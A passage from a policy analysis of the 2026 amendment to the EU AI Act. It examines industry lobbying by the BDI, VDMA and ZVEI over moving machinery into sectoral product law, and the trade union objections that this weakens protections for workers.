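Shared wording suggests a joint campaign. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025) refers to "the limits of applying horizontal AI rules to established sectoral frameworks". The BDI's February paper contains the same words, and the surrounding arguments, on late standards and overstretched notified bodies, appear in the same order. DIGITALEUROPE published first, so the BDI may have borrowed the passage, or both may have used a common draft. The BDI offered no legal wording for the merger to compare with the final law.

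The timing suggests that the BDI's February paper did not bring about fixed dates, the one demand that the BDI won outright. The presidency sent member states a text with fixed dates on 18 February, five days before the date on the paper. Denmark, Ireland, Estonia, Sweden and Germany supported fixed dates in their comments. The cause of the merger is harder to judge. Parliament adopted it a month after the paper, but DIGITALEUROPE and Orgalim were also campaigning for it.

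The German Lobbyregister entry shows whom the BDI approached in Berlin, but not whether anyone acted on its paper. In its comments in Brussels, due three days later, Germany agreed with the BDI on fixed dates, deleting the codes for notified bodies and allowing more time to mark the output of industrial AI. It also mentioned legal questions that industry had recently raised.

Yet the government took some positions of its own. It wanted a delay of 12 months, not the BDI's 24. It also wanted companies to keep registering systems that they had judged not to be high-risk, although the BDI had welcomed the removal of this duty. The government's comments refer back to positions from October 2025 and January 2026, which predate the BDI's paper.

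On 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the Hannover Messe, Germany's main industrial fair, that he would push to exempt industrial AI "where possible" from what he called a regulatory straitjacket, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). This was much closer to the BDI's position than the February comments. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that Germany "pushed hard" to limit the Act's reach over industry. The Council still refused concessions four days after the speech, but accepted the machinery move two weeks later. German pressure is a plausible reason for that change, but Parliament was pressing for the same thing, and neither report says that the BDI persuaded Merz.

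VDMA's demands were closer to the final law than those of any other German association. It preferred the full merger but insisted that "at least" the Machinery Regulation move to Section B. The BDI did not ask for special treatment of machinery alone until the final talks. VDMA also wanted the relief mechanism to use delegated acts, because the Council has little power to stop implementing acts. IAPP's report on the May deal still referred to implementing acts, but the published Article 2(13) provides for delegated acts.

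But VDMA had also warned against a halfway solution, saying it would rather keep the original rules than accept one that created more confusion. It opposed combining the transfer of machinery with new wording on health and safety requirements. The final law transfers machinery and orders the Commission to write such requirements, so VDMA got the transfer on terms it had opposed.

The electrical industry association ZVEI published its case for the merger on 30 April, the day after the talks broke off, and listed papers by the BDI and DIGITALEUROPE among its sources. In March, DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) brought together makers of construction equipment, machine tools and medical imaging devices. The European Round Table for Industry, a forum of chief executives and chairs of large companies, also signed, so big manufacturers had their own representation in the campaign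 too.

The BDI and the German government both wanted to delete the codes for notified bodies and allow more time to mark industrial AI output, but they got neither change. Agreement between the two was not enough to change the law. On machinery, they also had the support of a majority in Parliament.

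## Does the AI Act duplicate product law, and does the sectoral route protect people as well?

The case for no longer applying the AI Act directly to machinery depends on two claims, both of which critics dispute. Industry says the Act made manufacturers repeat work that product law already required, and that people are just as safe when the AI requirements apply through product law.

### Where the two laws clash

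Industry's best examples come from medical devices. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) argue in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* that this is the wrong measure for medicine. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Medical device law instead requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The order of the steps is also unclear, because device law requires this evidence before the maker adds the CE mark, while the AI Act, on their reading, suggests that the mark comes first.

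ZVEI adds that the two laws treat "substantial modifications" differently. Such changes can trigger a new assessment, so a maker that retrains its software might need reassessment under one law but not the other. Merging the files does not help, because the requirements differ.

The evidence for machinery is thinner and mostly concerns definitions. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Act defines "safety component" independently of the product laws. Before the 2026 change, a machine builder could therefore have had to classify the same part twice, with different results.

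### What the Act adds

In recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers argue instead that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. They describe the high-risk requirements as a response to risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

The case that the AI Act adds something to product law is strongest where machine learning performs a safety function. A traditional light curtain stops a machine when something breaks its beam. It fails when one of its parts fails, and engineers know how to test for that. A vision system with gaps in its training data can miss a person even when every part works. Component tests do not detect this kind of failure, so the Act's data rules add something here.

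The European Commission makes a broader version of this argument on its AI Act website, where it says existing laws are not enough to address the specific challenges of AI. But its example is a hiring decision that nobody can explain, which has little to do with machines.

Recital 37 also overstates the case. In recital 42 of the same regulation, lawmakers concede that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", and in recital 5 they accept that product law sometimes achieves the same or a higher level of protection. The Machinery Regulation already deals with two of the listed risks, malicious attacks and unpredictable behaviour in machines that keep learning. These inconsistencies probably reflect the bargaining between Parliament and the Council. The recitals support only the modest claim that some requirements overlap for some products.

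### How makers can merge the paperwork

Three provisions of the AI Act let a maker combine its files and procedures. For example, a maker of software that looks for tumours on X-rays can use them, but must still comply with both the AI Act and product law.

Medical device law already requires the company to manage risks. Under Article 9(10) of the AI Act, it can add AI risks to that process, such as the software performing worse on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Under Article 17(3), it can add its procedures for collecting and labelling data to its existing quality management system. Article 8(2) covers tests, reports and other documents, so the company can put its results for different groups of patients into the existing technical file. Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that device law requires.

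The requirements themselves remain, so where both laws cover the same subject, someone has to compare the rules and work out how to satisfy both. A manufacturer whose product law doesn't require a quality management system has to set one up under the AI Act, although the 2026 regulation extends a simplified version to all small and medium-sized firms.

The AI Act now also has a different kind of rule, which removes the second check altogether. It repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The Commission could create similar relief under the new Article 2(13). Until it does, the AI Act prevents duplicate procedures much more than it prevents duplicate requirements.

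Lawmakers also responded to the BDI's July 2025 complaint about compulsory outside assessment. According to Recital 20, a product with high-risk AI need not "automatically undergo" an assessment by a notified body. Where product law lets the maker rely on harmonised standards instead, the maker can still do so, but only if standards also cover the AI requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet.

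### Evidence on costs, standards and notified bodies

Most of the numbers cited in this dispute come from parties to it. The white paper by Hacker and colleagues is more independent, but the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it, and the German AI Association supported it.

The study draws on 15 online interviews from September and October 2025, most of them 38 to 55 minutes long, and a workshop with 15 participants. Hacker and colleagues chose participants to cover a broad range of views, including companies in banking, health care, manufacturing and the car industry as well as civil society organisations. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

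The companies broadly welcomed the AI Act. They struggled most with how it combines with other EU laws, and the white paper concludes that the Act "itself is not the main obstacle". The online bank N26 estimated an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on risk management in banks. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a health software company, saw human oversight as the only really new element. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, liked the Act's transparency but disliked having to write and update "20 or 50 required documents".

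A small, deliberately selected sample can show which problems occur, but not how common or expensive they are. The companies quoted on overlaps with sectoral rules work in banking and medical technology. For machinery, the white paper relies mainly on legal analysis and quotes no manufacturer that had to do the same work under both the AI Act and machinery law.

Civil society participants disagreed with much of the companies' case. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, said that nobody yet knew how the Act would work in practice and that the EU should enforce it before changing it. Others accepted that the Act and sectoral law needed better integration but did not see this as an immediate priority.

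The white paper may also be the source of figures that the BDI used without citing one. Hacker and colleagues mention roughly 35 standardisation projects, at least twelve months to implement some standards, and only six months between publication and the start of the duties. Khubbeeva and Pühl gave the same three numbers four months later, but they wrote that "even a single standard typically requires" twelve months, while the companies in the white paper had said this only of some standards.

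According to ZVEI, the Commission estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €319,000 for a single high-risk AI product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the maker can build on existing systems such as risk management. ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher. Neither estimate measures how much of the work repeats product law. If they describe comparable products, building on existing systems reduces the cost by about 87% to 93%, which suggests that the merging provisions save a lot of money.

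ZVEI also puts the cost of the two-track system at €30 billion over five years but gives no calculation. Even at €319,000 per product, it would take about 94,000 products to reach that total.

The delays to standards are much better documented. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. The Official Journal published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026. The others are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as not specific to any sector. Manufacturers therefore have to fit it to their industry's own standards themselves. In recital 21, lawmakers want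 the Commission to request standards that combine the two sets of rules.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties but a weaker reason to move them into product law, because the machinery sector will now need its own AI standards, which will also take time. ZVEI replies that the old system also lacked standards and assessors, and that standards written for one sector will fit its products better.

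There is hardly any data on the capacity of notified bodies. The BDI and companies in the white paper reported capacity problems, and the European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that the designation of assessment bodies was running late, but none of them published figures on waiting times or staff.

For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the 2026 regulation lets bodies that already work under Section A product laws assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so it mainly helps makers that want an early assessment. The regulation gives these bodies legal authority but no additional staff. Similarly, moving machinery to Section B removes the need for a second designation, but somebody still has to check the new AI requirements.

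### What workers could lose

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the change for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) make its case with an imaginary forklift truck. The truck's AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

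Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. They conclude that safeguards for workers will remain uncertain until August 2028. They also object that this risk was unnecessary because the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

They are largely right about data and quality management, but the claim is too broad. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, points out that from January 2027 the forklift's maker must include the dangers of AI in its risk assessment, whatever class the AI Act puts the system in. The Machinery Regulation's rules on malicious attacks also apply, as do its rules on logs if the braking system keeps learning. But those logs serve only to prove compliance to an authority, so the driver and the safety representative might never see them.

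Some manufacturers wanted even the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity and AI rules to apply later. A joint industry paper of September 2025, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warned that companies and authorities might interpret the regulation's new requirements differently, which weakens the claim that product law already covers AI adequately. The starting date did not change, and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, stresses that the essential safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime.

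The forklift's maker would have had until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A instead of moving to Section B, because the 2026 regulation postponed the duties for every product in Annex I. The duties were originally due in August 2027, so workers lose one year of these protections to the general delay.

The sectoral route could protect people sooner in one respect. The AI Act exempts later units of a model already on sale, whereas product law normally applies to each unit sold. The BDI noted this difference in February 2026. Unless the Commission adds a transitional rule, new forklifts of an old model would have to meet the machinery requirements from August 2028.

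The fear that the transfer will weaken safeguards has a firmer basis. The Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, while Article 2(13) allows relief for other products only where their own law offers "equivalent or higher" protection. "Consistent" is probably the looser standard. The Commission also has to reflect only the "relevant" requirements, and must do so through health and safety rules. Safeguards against discrimination that poses no physical danger could therefore disappear.

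The Commission's list does not include the duties of employers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to monitor how it works and to assign qualified people to oversee it. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. Since the move, Article 26 no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine, and the delegated acts do not have to replace it.

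How much this matters is debatable. Hacker and colleagues argue that liability law already requires companies to monitor the products they use. They also doubt that the EU's powers over the internal market allow it to make rules on workers' rights. But a duty to pay damages after an accident does not require companies to tell safety representatives beforehand that a forklift uses AI to brake.

The transfer also has no fallback. Hacker and colleagues had proposed moving most Section A laws to Section B, on condition that any law without AI rules by 2 August 2028 would return to Section A. Lawmakers adopted that date for machinery but not the condition, so the AI Act's duties do not come back automatically if the Commission is late or if Parliament or the Council rejects its draft. Allowing for the longest objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the beginning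 of April 2028 to meet the August date.

Ståhl and Romani are also right that standards cannot fill the gap. Machine builders may use the AI Act's standards for now, but most of the AI requirements those standards are supposed to satisfy still have to be written into the Machinery Regulation. A forklift maker that follows a future standard on training data would do so voluntarily, and a competitor could ignore it until the delegated acts apply.

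### Several versions of one rule

The ETUC also warns of unnecessary fragmentation. A supplier might sell the same camera for detecting people to robot makers and lift makers. From August 2028, the camera will have to meet the AI rules in machinery law when used in robots and those of the AI Act when used in lifts. If these rules differ on logs or test data, the supplier would need two sets of evidence for one product, which would be a new kind of double regulation.

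The objection was stronger against the full merger that the BDI wanted, which could have produced a separate version for each of the twelve product laws. The BDI's answer was a proposed ban on sectoral rules that go beyond the AI Act. This would not have prevented separate versions, because two sectors can require different log formats without either going beyond the Act.

ZVEI replies that interpretations could already diverge, because many national authorities supervise the market. That is true, but it is easier to correct different readings of one text, through courts and guidelines, than to correct differences between separate texts. The temporary use of AI Act standards in machinery keeps the two regimes fairly close.

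### The view that little has changed

Criticism of the 2026 regulation also comes from the opposite side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's main faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only buy the EU time.

This fits medical devices, lifts and toys fairly well, since their makers have so far gained a year and the prospect of exemptions. It is less fair for machinery, where one of the two laws largely no longer applies. But Raposo objects to the amount of regulation, which the sectoral route does not necessarily reduce. If the Commission transfers the requirements faithfully, it will satisfy much of the ETUC's case but do almost nothing to address Raposo's complaint.

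### The Commission's work by late 2026

The machinery requirements that both sides rely on did not exist in late 2026. On 11 November, IBF Solutions still described the delegated acts and a request for AI standards in machinery as "envisaged", and no draft of the acts appears to have been public by then.

The European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on using Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) to avoid duplicate work. The guidelines will cover the product laws in Section A, so they will come too late for the dispute over machinery and will mainly help makers of products such as medical devices and lifts. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification date from May 2026, two months before the new definition of a safety component took effect, and the Commission says their examples may be updated later.
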